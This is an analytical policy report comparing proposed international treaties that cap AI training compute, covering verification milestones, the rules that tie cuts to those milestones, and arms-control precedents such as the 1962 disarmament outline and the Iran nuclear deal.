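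Few milestones pass every test, and fewer do with each cut to the cap. For a ceiling of 10²⁶, declarations, inspections and a chip balance could probably provide most of the verification needed with existing technology, if governments allowed enough access. At 10²⁵, satellites contribute little, so the parties would have to rely on near-perfect chip records and on monitoring equipment that is still being piloted. At 10²⁴, a violation takes about 160 H100s, which is far fewer than the thousands of chips Baker and colleagues considered and close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten found nothing visible from outside.

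A drafter who wants to include that last cut can't yet say which tool will verify it. The treaty could still set the standard now, so that researchers know what they have to build, and leave open how inspectors meet it. The standard could be, for example, a 90% chance of finding 160 missing H100-equivalents within 60 days.

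## Comparing the order of steps in published AI proposals

The most detailed proposals for limiting AI development generally set a strict limit early and relax it as verification improves. This reverses the order of a waiting rule, which delays each cut until verification is ready. Under these proposals, chips that inspectors can't check stay switched off, or all new training stays paused, until the checks work. A government that delays inspections then loses the use of its own chips, whereas under a waiting rule it could continue training.

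Three proposals are detailed enough to compare step by step. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, in July 2026. In November 2026, the same group published a much smaller proposal, which companies could begin without a treaty. Companies would publish audited figures on how they use their chips, then cap the share used to make AI more capable.

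The proposals can be compared by which step comes first, what must be verified before the limit takes effect, who may change the limit, and what happens if verification is inadequate.

### What each proposal would limit

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would regulate new training runs by size. Parties would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data for review, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so the treaty could not recall them, but it could limit how much developers improve them.

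Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained below it with current algorithms not to be dangerous, and because it leaves some room for better algorithms. They describe all their numbers as guesses. The threshold was slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moving to it from a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a hundredfold cut in one step. Verification is also weakest at this level, since about 160 H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

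The draft therefore restricts hardware too. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Chips count as a group if they share a site, have a fast connection or work on the same task, so an owner couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two rooms. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

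This leaves very little room for another cut. If the parties lowered the ceiling to 10²³ FLOP, 16 unmonitored chips could exceed it in 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, the parties would have to monitor every group of two or more H100s. Scher and colleagues think the hardware limit might have to come down to eight chips, which would support a ceiling of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The parties would need that lower ceiling within eight months if efficiency grew threefold a year, or within five months if it grew sixfold. The draft relies on its research restrictions to slow this growth.

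Plan A would cap what models can do rather than how much compute they use. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would raise the cap at the same time and rate, while companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba kept training models below it in monitored data centres.

A rising limit on capability can still require a falling limit on compute. If the two countries let effective compute double every year while algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold, the compute limit would have to fall by a factor of three each year. Plan A favors slowing algorithmic progress and letting compute grow, but it would also need a schedule of compute cuts if algorithmic progress couldn't be slowed enough.

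The November proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. It defines this research broadly as any work that makes AI more capable, even if that work also helps with safety. Examples include experiments to improve algorithms, producing training data and training more capable models. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. A blog post of the same title (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 and moving the rest to serving customers and safety research.

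A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute allows more compute as the company buys chips. If a company doubled its compute every year, 15% of its total would exceed 64% of its original total in a little over two years. Such a cap can slow a company for a while, but it can't hold capability at a fixed level unless regulators keep lowering the percentage or also limit the total.

### What comes first

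Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might arrive at their treaty. They call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips and begin research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems every year, and notify each other before large training runs.
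3. They negotiate the training ban and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. They put the treaty into effect.
5. Governments use the time gained to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Once they have solved those problems, they allow its development.

Research on verification begins three stages before the ban, and testing begins one stage before. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to establish in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they haven't exchanged the annual reports or notices of training runs that the stage also includes. The stages have no dates, so a government could spend years in the first two while training continued without limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft presents the sequence as one plausible path, since MIRI doesn't expect governments to go straight to the full treaty. It suggests that a near miss,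 public pressure or a better understanding of the dangers could make governments move faster.

In the Plan A scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029. They declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. Training resumes only after long negotiations, and frontier companies must then publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

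In the scenario, the parties pause again in the mid-2030s, this time when models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those models to work on AI safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI Futures Project puts the date at 2030 if nobody intervenes.

The November proposal starts with regular reports on what a company uses its compute for, which an independent auditor checks. The group calls these verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit short of switching the chips off needs these disclosures, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. For example, if a company promises to get approval before each large training run, auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company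 reports and that the company has no other chips. They would need the same evidence for a promise to delay using a new model inside the company.

Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once when it ended, though someone might steal them before then. A compute ceiling has the same weakness if research continues freely under it, so a drafter who plans to relax the ceiling later should expect a jump in capability at that point.

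Domestic rules could also come before an international deal. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If so, the United States could move first and accept weaker checks on China, because China would gain less by cheating. The argument weakens as Chinese laboratories become able to advance without copying American methods.

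### What has to work before the limit binds

The MIRI draft requires less verification before the training ban than its stages suggest. In the third stage the two countries test their verification protocols, but Scher and colleagues set no standard for passing, and the treaty does not make the ban depend on the results. The ban would apply as soon as the treaty entered into force, because the draft sets no later start date for it. Each government would then have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, bring them into declared facilities and file a register of them.

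At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, about 240 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in those 120 days. Inspectors might struggle to find a cluster that small at any time, and before the register exists they would have no list to compare it with. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. To find smaller ones, governments would have to go through sales records, question technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips.

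Scher and colleagues also consider bringing the largest sites under monitoring first. Governments might have 10 days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on down. They think this could better match inspectors' growing capacity. However, it would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters. This comes close to tying each step to verification, but the steps follow a calendar, so the next deadline would arrive even if inspectors had not finished with the larger sites.

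Plan A needs good verification mainly for when training resumes. During the pause, inspectors would only have to confirm that chips were running finished models, which is easier than checking the size and purpose of each training run. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years. That is optimistic but not absurd, since Harack and colleagues allow a few years of serious effort, and Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features inside chips to take two to five years.

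If governments started this work only when they signed the deal in 2029, the equipment would be ready in 2030 or 2031 at best. In the same scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. The pause would therefore have to rely on cruder checks during the most dangerous period, and a delay in signing could use up all the time left before superintelligence. Governments can avoid much of this risk by paying for the research now, which doesn't require a treaty.

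In the audit Dean and Larsen describe for the disclosures, a company would log every job on its chips, who ran it, and how many hours of chip time it took. AI systems and human reviewers would classify each job as capabilities work or not. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the work it had classified as non-capabilities. An outside auditor would check the figures.

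Dean and Larsen judge that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A binding cap would give companies a strong reason to move work onto outside chips or relabel it, and staff might do so without anyone planning to deceive. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong incentives to do this.

Suppose an audit could miss capabilities research that uses 6% of a company's total compute. A company that reported 15% might then be using 21%, and a regulator who wanted to be sure that actual use stayed within 15% would have to set the reported limit at 9%. Both 21% and 9% are far below the 64% in the illustration, so an audit of this quality could verify a large slowdown.

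The same audit couldn't enforce a compute ceiling at a large company. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% would be 60,000 chips, which could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days. A drafter could use disclosures to begin a slowdown, but a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP or lower would need the more exact checks on individual chips and training runs.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean the point at which AI systems improve AI so quickly that humans can no longer control its progress. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put Plan A or a halt like MIRI's in place. So the cap would be a stopgap while the parties build the verification needed for a stronger measure.

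### When the checks fall short

Article VII of the MIRI draft has the clearest rule for inadequate verification. Inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously. If the treaty's technical body decided it couldn't adequately rule out forbidden training on some chips, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

The technical body could also impose restrictions short of a shutdown, such as requiring slow connections between groups of chips to rule out large-scale training. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. That would make the treaty easier to accept, though other countries might consider the arrangement unfair.

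Article VI applies a similar rule to chip factories. Production stops where inspectors can't track the chips, and may resume when the technical body declares that tracking is acceptable. The draft doesn't say how many missing chips would make tracking unacceptable, and a usable version would need to specify a number.

The cost of these rules depends on how long they apply. If inspectors had continuous access, many data centres might keep running permitted work from the start. Where access wasn't enough, the chips might sit idle for years while engineers finished the verification technology, and some would be obsolete before anyone could turn them back on. David (in Somerville) concludes that better verification tools would make a treaty cheaper and more likely.

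The draft's voting rules weaken the shutdown considerably. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body, and each member could veto that body's decisions. Either government could therefore apparently block a finding that its own chips had to be switched off.

Challenge inspections have the same flaw, because they require consensus in the Council, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. The MIRI draft has both countries gather their own intelligence, and it permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against dangerous projects. But a government would prefer an inspection to a choice between doing nothing and bombing a data centre.

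A drafter could fix this by requiring chips to stay off until both governments agreed that inspectors could verify their use. A veto would then prolong the shutdown instead of preventing it.

Plan A gives a less definite answer. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier, slower, more frantic and more expensive, but would not be a reason to abandon it. However, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, argues that the parties should build many new data centres only if fast growth brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the parties could reliably destroy the new compute if the deal collapsed.

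The scenario places China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia to make it credible that, if the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its chips to keep its rival from seizing them. By Larsen's reasoning, the parties should stop adding data centres if verification fell behind, even if they continued with the rest of Plan A.

Dean and Larsen rely more on publicity and the law. Each disclosure would include an estimate of its error and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They recommend that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with real liability for false statements, such as financial reporting. This could work well on executives who fear prosecution. It would do much less to reassure China about an American company, or the United States about a Chinese one, because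 each government would rely on the other's courts.

### Who may change the limit

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can change the training thresholds, but either member of the Executive Council can veto the change. In an emergency, the body's Director-General can lower the thresholds immediately. The lower thresholds lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, so either the United States or China can block a lasting cut. The emergency power could still be useful, since 30 days is enough time to halt a dangerous training run and call a meeting.

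Evidence about models' capabilities, not about verification, would prompt these cuts. Article XIII allows the technical body to test models trained within the limits, and the body could lower the thresholds if those models turned out more capable than expected. No article requires it to show first that inspectors could detect a violation of the new threshold. The body might therefore have good reason to cut the ceiling to 10²³ FLOP while sixteen-chip clusters remained unmonitored.

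A conference would review the whole treaty every three years. If efficiency kept growing three- to sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 to 216 between conferences. Research restrictions should slow this, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter. Most cuts would have to go through the technical body, where a single veto can block them.

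In Plan A, the United States and China raise the ceiling together, and other countries take part without a full vote. When one side dislikes another's research, the authors say, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that states would be reluctant to sign because Plan A has no real procedure for settling disagreements. The objection is fair, because a government that gives up control of its chips will want to know who decides whether a new training method is safe and what happens if nobody can agree.

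However, deadlock does less harm under Plan A than it would under a falling compute cap. If the parties can't agree to raise a capability limit, the most capable permitted model gets no better. A compute cap that they can't agree to lower permits ever more capable models as efficiency improves. A schedule of cuts that used Plan A's joint decision-making would need to reverse the default, so that each cut happened unless both sides agreed to stop it.

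A company that adopted the 15% cap voluntarily could presumably drop it. Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a constant cap on research compute, from conditional pacing, where restrictions depend on risk assessments or the capabilities of particular models. Under a conditional scheme, one company might have to slow down while another didn't, or the same company might slow down one week and speed up the next. Auditors would have to verify the condition as well as the compute, which is a reason to begin with a constant cap.

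### Would governments follow these plans?

Critics of Plan A doubt its political feasibility more than its engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan has an alarmed American president quickly taking control of the leading laboratories, reorganising their computing and binding the country to inspections for a decade. But private owners hold the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property and constitutional disputes. Friedman also questions whether third parties such as Taiwan, the main source of advanced AI chips, would cooperate.

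These objections affect the timetable as well as the chance of a deal. A court order that kept inspectors out of one large company for six months would delay the chip count for the whole country. If training could resume only after the count, the delay would mostly hurt the companies waiting to train. But if cuts to the cap had to wait for the count, the same delay would keep the cap high and give companies a reason to sue.

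AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices governments make. In *additional research for plan a*, a team member wrote that they wanted scenarios for less desirable plans that might be easier to implement. The November proposal fits that description, since a few willing companies could try it without waiting for Congress or the Chinese government.

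The disagreement between Plan A and MIRI's halt depends largely on how long a deal could last. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another dangerous race. It therefore wants to use the deal to develop safer AI before that happens. The halt makes more sense if one expects the deal to last, or thinks that more capable models would add more danger than help. AI Futures Project is uncertain about this, and its preferred version of a halt would also stop first, then resume after several years of planning.

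A halt needs less verification at first, because inspectors can leave doubtful chips switched off, but that verification has to stay effective as algorithms improve. Plan A needs more verification sooner, because training resumes within a few years and the number of data centres grows. Slow progress in verification favours a longer halt. If hidden projects are hard to find even with good verification, the case for Plan A is stronger, because a long halt would give those projects time to catch up.

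### Cuts without milestones

Other proposals differ over whether limits or checks come first. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap. It would have committed its parties to negotiate an international agency to enforce the cap, so the cap would have come before the agency. This order would have put a limit in place quickly, but until the agency existed, each government would have had to rely on its own intelligence gathering to detect cheating.

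In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that uses a compute threshold to decide which projects need strict oversight. Auditors would examine models, information security and company governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause would therefore depend on the danger of a project, not on whether inspectors could find a secret one. The Institute for Progress puts preparation first, recommending that the United States and China use dialogue to prepare verification, alongside a research consortium that it wants the US government to help lead.

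None of the three detailed proposals sets out a series of cuts that each depend on a named verification milestone. MIRI's draft makes one very large cut and leaves later ones to the technical body. Plan A pauses training and then raises its limit. Larsen and Dean propose a single cap. Their authors all think the danger is close, which is probably why they would rather stop or slow development first than let it continue while inspectors get ready. A drafter who wants gradual cuts can still borrow the factory rule, the shutdown of unverifiable chips and the audit with a stated error, but will have to write the link between milestones and cuts from scratch.

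| | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A | Disclosures and a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first | In the hypothetical stages, chip tracking and tests of verification, then the ban | A US–China deal, declarations of chips and a pause in training | Audited reports on how companies use their compute |
| What must be verified before the limit binds | No test that inspectors have to pass; registers of chips follow within 120 days | For the pause, that chips only run finished models; for new training, that monitored sites follow the rules | How the company divides its compute, with an error of about 6% if auditors take added measures |
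| Who may change the limit | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes the change | The United States and China together | The company, unless regulation makes the cap mandatory |
| What happens if verification is inadequate | Owners switch off the chips, and factories stop production | The plan becomes slower, riskier and more expensive, and the case for new data centres fails | The company reports unresolved discrepancies and may face liability for false statements |

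## Writing the rule that ties a cut to a milestone

A milestone has no effect until a treaty specifies what happens if the parties reach it or miss it. There are four basic rules for lowering the cap. It can fall on a fixed date, only when inspectors meet the milestone, or when the first of these occurs. It can also fall by default unless the parties find verification inadequate.

### One cut under four rules

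Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the parties plan to cut to 10²⁵. They hope verification will be ready after 18 months. The milestone is that inspectors have at least a 90% chance of detecting within 60 days that 1,600 H100s are missing, which is enough chips to break the new ceiling. Verification might be ready early, in month 12, or late, in month 30.

With a fixed timetable, the ceiling falls in month 18 whether or not inspectors can verify compliance. A government can stop the cut only by persuading the others to amend the treaty or by leaving it. If verification takes until month 30, the parties spend a year under a ceiling they can't check, which gives honest governments a reason to help the inspectors but gives any government that plans to cheat a reason to obstruct them.

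Under a milestone rule, the ceiling falls in month 12 or month 30, depending on when inspectors meet the standard. Supporters of the cut have to prove that verification works. Any government whose sites the inspectors need to visit can block the cut by being slow, so the rule errs towards cutting too late.

If the cut comes at the milestone or in month 18, whichever is earlier, supporters have to prove readiness only if they want an early cut. A government can delay the cut until month 18 but no longer, so the cut may come too early if progress in verification is slow. A government that dislikes the cut also has no reason to help inspectors before month 18, because success would only bring the cut forward. Unless that government gains something by passing early, the cut will usually come in month 18.

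A default rule puts the burden of proof on opponents of the cut, and its effect depends on who can declare verification inadequate. If either government can do so alone, each can veto the cut, and the rule works much like a milestone rule. If both must agree, a government that wants the cut can insist on it however bad the inspections are, and the rule works much like a fixed timetable.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | Who can block the cut | Cut if checks are ready in month 12 | Cut if checks are ready in month 30 |
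|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | Nobody | Nobody, short of amendment or withdrawal | Month 18 | Month 18, a year too early |
| Milestone only | Supporters, that checks work | Any party that can delay the checks | Month 12 | Month 30 |
| Milestone or date, whichever is earlier | Supporters, if they want an early cut | Any party that can delay the checks, but only until month 18 | Month 12 | Month 18, a year too early |
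| Default unless the parties find checks inadequate | Opponents, that checks don't work | Whoever can make that finding | Month 18 | Month 18, or later if the finding succeeds |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose inspectors go through 29 blind trials. Under the milestone rule, they must show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of violations, which requires catching every violation in the trials. Under the default rule, opponents must show with the same confidence that inspectors detect fewer than 90%, which takes at least seven misses. If inspectors miss between one and six, neither side can prove its claim, so whether the ceiling falls depends on which rule applies.

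Both tests often give the wrong result. Inspectors who really detect 97% of violations would fail the first 59% of the time, and inspectors who detect only 80% would pass the second 64% of the time. Only more trials would reduce both errors.

### The 1962 outline treaty

The United States included a milestone rule in the plan for general and complete disarmament that it presented in Geneva in April 1962. The United Nations' *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* (1962) gives the text and two later amendments. In the first three-year stage, the major powers would cut each main type of weapon by 30%, a tenth of the original stock each year. In the next three years, they would halve what was left. In the last stage, they would give up everything except what they needed to keep order at home.

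The yearly cuts within a stage followed the calendar, but moving to the next stage required a decision. The parties first had to do everything the current stage required and make all the preparations for the next, including those for verification. The second stage also couldn't begin until every militarily significant state had joined the treaty. Communist China took no part in the talks, so it could have held up the second stage by staying out.

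A Control Council, with the major powers as permanent members, would review these conditions in the last three months of a stage. If a permanent member said that the parties had not met them, it could extend the stage by up to three months. If it still objected then, the question would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China (then represented by the government in Taipei) each had a veto.

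On 8 August the Americans took the Security Council out of the procedure. Under their amendment, moving to the next stage would need the votes of two-thirds of the Control Council, including both the United States and the Soviet Union. This cut the number of governments that could each block the move on their own from five to two. The Control Council would decide "in the light of specified criteria", but the outline didn't specify any. It also didn't say what would happen if the vote failed again after the three-month extension.

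The idea of a test between stages was not controversial. The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted it in their joint statement of 1961, and the Soviet draft treaty also included such a test, as the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977) records.

But if a rival can block the second stage, a government has to judge the treaty by what it gets from the first. The American plan would stop the production of nuclear material for weapons and cut missiles and bombers in the first stage, but it left cuts in the nuclear weapons themselves until the second. One delegate in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which was negotiating in Geneva, objected that only the Soviet draft could remove the nuclear danger in the first stage. The transition rule doesn't fully explain this objection, since Moscow had other reasons to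 press for early nuclear cuts, but it does explain why promising cuts in the second stage was a poor answer.

The parties never reached a vote on a transition. In 1963 the Czechoslovak delegate was still asking the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament why the talks had produced no result. The next New Year's Eve, Khrushchev spoke of limiting the arms race step by step, and governments turned to narrower agreements. The 1962 outline is therefore evidence of what the two powers were willing to propose, but not of how a milestone rule works in practice. If a compute treaty has a similar veto, this history suggests that the first cut should be worth having even if no others follow.

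### The Iran deal's Transition Day

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, went into operation and used a different rule at each of two important steps. *Annex V*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the sequence.

On Implementation Day of the Iran nuclear deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to verify that Iran had carried out a list of nuclear measures, and the other side had to lift many of its sanctions at the same time. The deal set no fallback date for this step, but the sanctions relief gave Iran a strong reason to pass quickly. The parties reached Implementation Day on 16 January 2016, 90 days after the deal took effect on 18 October 2015. According to EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement*, the deal reduced Iran's enrichment capacity by about 75% and its stock of enriched uranium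 by about 90%.

A milestone rule therefore works well when the party that must meet the milestone wants what follows from meeting it. A cut in a compute ceiling usually creates the opposite incentive, because a government that helps the inspectors gets a tighter limit. A drafter can copy the Iranian incentive by attaching a benefit to the milestone, such as permission to import more chips for monitored data centres.

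On Transition Day, the EU was due to end most of its remaining nuclear and missile sanctions, and the United States was to seek legislation ending its own. Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The day would come eight years after the deal took effect, or earlier if the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all of Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which normally takes inspectors years of wide access.

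The conclusion could bring the relief forward, but Iran would eventually get the relief without it. Some limits on Iran's own programme also loosened on set dates. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Iran could start making limited numbers of advanced centrifuges after eight years, and make and install more after ten.

The rest of the agreement broke down first, and the IAEA never reached the broader conclusion. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, which removed much of Iran's reason to comply. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. By September 2023 its stock of enriched uranium was more than 18 times the permitted amount, according to the UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023).

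Most of the remaining UN restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme still expired as scheduled on 18 October 2023. Caves and Lincy (2023), in *A Necessary Transition to Sanctions Convergence*, write that this happened "with little fanfare", although they considered the deal itself a dead letter. Britain, France and Germany refused to lift their own measures. Britain also moved 84 UN listings of people and organisations into its own sanctions system (UK government, *UK Statement on Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day*, 2023).

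Iran benefited from the date after the collapse, although the date did not cause the collapse. A short condition, like the one on the deal's last step, could have prevented this. That step would take place after ten years only if the Security Council had not reinstated its earlier sanctions. Transition Day had no such condition.

The deal also contained a default rule, known as snapback. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, though Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. Their right to trigger snapback would have expired on 18 October.

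### Which properties make a good condition

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when the parties to an AI agreement should raise a limit on training compute. Finke reviews earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds none that defines when its purpose has been achieved and it should therefore end. Most only explain how a dissatisfied state can leave.

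Finke judges a condition by four properties. It should be accurate, so that the parties meet it only when they have dealt with the danger, even if companies work hard to meet it on paper. It should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell whether the parties have met it. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving governments a way out if their view of AI changes. And it should have precedent in treaties that worked.

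Finke ranks the criteria in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy. Progress in preparing for advanced AI scores high on accuracy, medium on verifiability and low on precedent. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

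Conditions for tightening the cap must be accurate, just like conditions for relaxing it. A company that wants a higher limit will try to make a relaxation condition look satisfied, but it will try to make a verification milestone look unmet so that the cap isn't cut. A milestone for a cut therefore has to be hard to fail on purpose, as well as hard to appear to meet without real progress.

When a milestone triggers a cut in the cap, its verifiability should rank higher than Finke places it, because capability keeps rising under the old cap while the parties argue over whether the milestone has been met. A crude count of missing chips may work better than a subtle judgement about readiness that two governments can dispute for a year.

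The sovereignty argument for allowing withdrawal also applies to a compute treaty, since a government that can't leave is more likely to cheat. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, based on how fast a company has built a frontier data centre. That period suits an outsider that still has to build one. But a party that leaves the treaty may already have the chips, and 16,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 18 days. The notice period therefore has to give the other parties enough time to respond, and four months may be too short.

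Precedents are weakest for tightening. Nobody used the 1962 rule, and the Iranian dates mostly loosened restrictions. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can speed up existing reductions by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds all parties. They have used this power several times, but no government believed that refrigerants would decide its rivalry with another country.

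Part of Finke's recommendation is that the agreement ends when the parties can't settle on conditions. That would be dangerous in a schedule of cuts, because a government that dislikes the ceiling could remove it by refusing to agree. The schedule needs to keep at least the existing ceiling in force during a deadlock.

### Who certifies the milestone

A technical body can judge whether inspectors passed their trials, but it can't decide how much risk a government should accept. The Iran deal separated these tasks. The negotiators decided in advance what each finding would lead to, and the IAEA reported the facts. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) asked the head of the IAEA to report serious concerns at any time to the agency's board and the Council in parallel, so neither body could keep a report from the other. This arrangement could not stop the United States from leaving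 the deal, even though the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was complying.

A political council can weigh things that trials don't measure, such as a rival's recent behaviour, but it will also weigh matters unrelated to verification, such as a trade dispute. If governments want a council, they can let it set the standard before the treaty starts and leave the technical body to apply that standard to each cut.

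Every additional veto makes a cut less likely, even when nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose verification is ready, and each government with a veto has a 90% chance of agreeing that it is, independently of the others. Two governments would agree 81% of the time, but five would all agree only 59% of the time. A rule that required consensus among dozens of parties would rarely produce a cut.

Great powers are reluctant to give up vetoes. The 1962 amendment kept one for each superpower. A year earlier, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, admitted that Moscow wanted a veto over how a control commission was run and promised to be "reasonable" in using it, according to a record published by the US State Department. With snapback, the powers accepted a rule that lets a veto end the status quo rather than preserve it, but the rule applied to Iran and not to them.

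A panel that decides by qualified majority is a possible compromise. Suppose it has seven members, and Washington names two, Beijing two and other countries three. If a decision requires five votes, neither government's two members can block it alone, but either pair can if it requires six. The other three members would come under heavy pressure, so they need long terms that neither government can cut short.

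### Settling anomalies

Some chips will always be missing from the records when a cut is due, so the treaty has to specify which of these cases can delay the cut. Negotiators faced a similar problem in August 1962, when they discussed how to handle a tremor that might be a secret nuclear test. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventy-Second Meeting* (1962) shows that Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on most of the procedure. An international commission would study the data. If it couldn't explain the event, it would ask the country concerned for clarification, and the commission and that country would then discuss further checks.

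They disagreed about whether the country had to admit inspectors. The Soviet delegate proposed inspection by invitation. The British delegate, Sir Michael Wright, replied that a violator would never invite inspectors, and quoted a Soviet negotiator who had said much the same in 1959. Wright pointed out that if the treaty made refusal a breach, a refusal would free the other parties from their obligations. If it didn't, they would have to either stay in the treaty or denounce it without proof that anyone had broken it.

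A compute treaty should therefore make refusing inspectors a breach, with a consequence short of ending the treaty. Stopping chip deliveries to the country until it admits the inspectors would be better than counting the unseen chips as missing, which would only delay the cut. Stopping deliveries would work only if the chip exporters, above all Taiwan, took part. The parties would also have to go ahead with a cut while inspectors knew less than planned, which a nervous government may not accept.

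Disputes also need a deadline. Britain, France and Germany took their complaint about Iran to the nuclear deal's dispute mechanism in January 2020. EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative as Coordinator of the Joint Commission* (2023) records that they still considered it unresolved more than three and a half years later, less than two weeks before Transition Day.

### Reversing a cut

Verification can get worse after a cut, for example because developers learn to spread a training run over more sites. If the ceiling then went back up automatically, any government that wanted a higher ceiling could get one by obstructing inspectors. A company with 160,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days, so even a short return to that ceiling could produce a model that lowering the ceiling again would not remove. Similarly, snapback restored the sanctions on Iran but couldn't undo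 the enrichment.

It is safer to keep the ceiling where it is and switch off any declared chips whose use inspectors can no longer verify. The parties should raise the ceiling only if the panel finds that one of them has exceeded it, because the others may then need to catch up. This rule leaves a compliant government exposed while verification is weak, which is a reason to set a high standard for verification before the cut.

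### Choosing the size of a cut

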